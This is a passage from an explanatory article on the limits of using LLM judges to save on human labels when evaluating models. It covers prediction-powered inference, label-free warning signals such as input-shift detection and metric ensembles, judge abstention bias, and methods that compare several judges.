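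The result assumes that the true score and the judge's verdict are both binary (right or wrong), that the labelled outputs are a uniform random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the questions. The judge is "no more accurate" than the model if its verdicts on the model's answers are right no more often than the answers are. This is a natural assumption when marking an answer is about as hard as giving one.

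Dorner and colleagues also consider judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, and find the same factor-of-two limit on the saving from prediction-powered inference. Sampling separately from easy and hard questions can save slightly more. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four. A larger saving is therefore possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with code that has good tests.

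In their experiments, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two for nearly every combination of judge and model. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the exceptions were leading models of 2024 judging the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Earlier work they cite seldom found gains above 50%. Today's judges are far better than those of 2024, but so are the models they grade, and the limit depends on how good the judge is relative to the model. A factor of two is still a useful saving for a team that pays experts by the hour, but the team would still need a few hundred labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), for instance, used at least 200 expert labels because such corrections became unstable with fewer.

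### Warnings that need no labels

Before paying for labels, a team would like to know whether a metric is failing. An input-shift detector compares new outputs with those in the validation set, for example by length, vocabulary or a language model's internal representation, and flags them if they differ. A team can also estimate uncertainty from the metric itself. One common method is to train several copies of the metric from different random starting points and treat large differences between their scores as a sign of uncertainty.

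Neither input-shift detection nor comparing copies of a metric measures how well the metric agrees with people. An input-shift detector will flag a harmless change of style, and it will probably miss a wrong year in an ordinary sentence. Copies of a metric trained on the same ratings are likely to make the same mistakes, so they can produce nearly identical wrong scores. A higher base rate can also cause a large error in the average, as it probably did for GenEval, without making any single output harder to judge.

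Recent evidence for such signals is mixed and mostly indirect. The cautious selection rule in *From Curiosity to Caution* succeeded, which supports using unfamiliarity as a warning when a system optimises against a metric, but does not show that unfamiliarity would also detect a gradual loss of agreement on ordinary outputs. Even Fiedler's diagnostics, which use human labels, gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics.

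Letting a judge abstain when it is unsure can also bias the comparison between models. Dorner and colleagues point out that this happens if abstentions depend on how well the evaluated model does, because those answers are left out. A model that is unusually good at hard questions would lose credit for many of them.

Comparing several judges is another way to do without human labels. The method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent after adjusting for features such as item difficulty. That assumption is doubtful for metrics trained on similar data, and even quite different translation metrics shared many of their errors in 2019. According to the paper, human labels are preferable when people can collect them and independence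 is less credible.

Detectors of this kind are easy enough to run on every new system. An alarm is a good reason to collect the next human sample early, but the absence of one does not justify postponing it.
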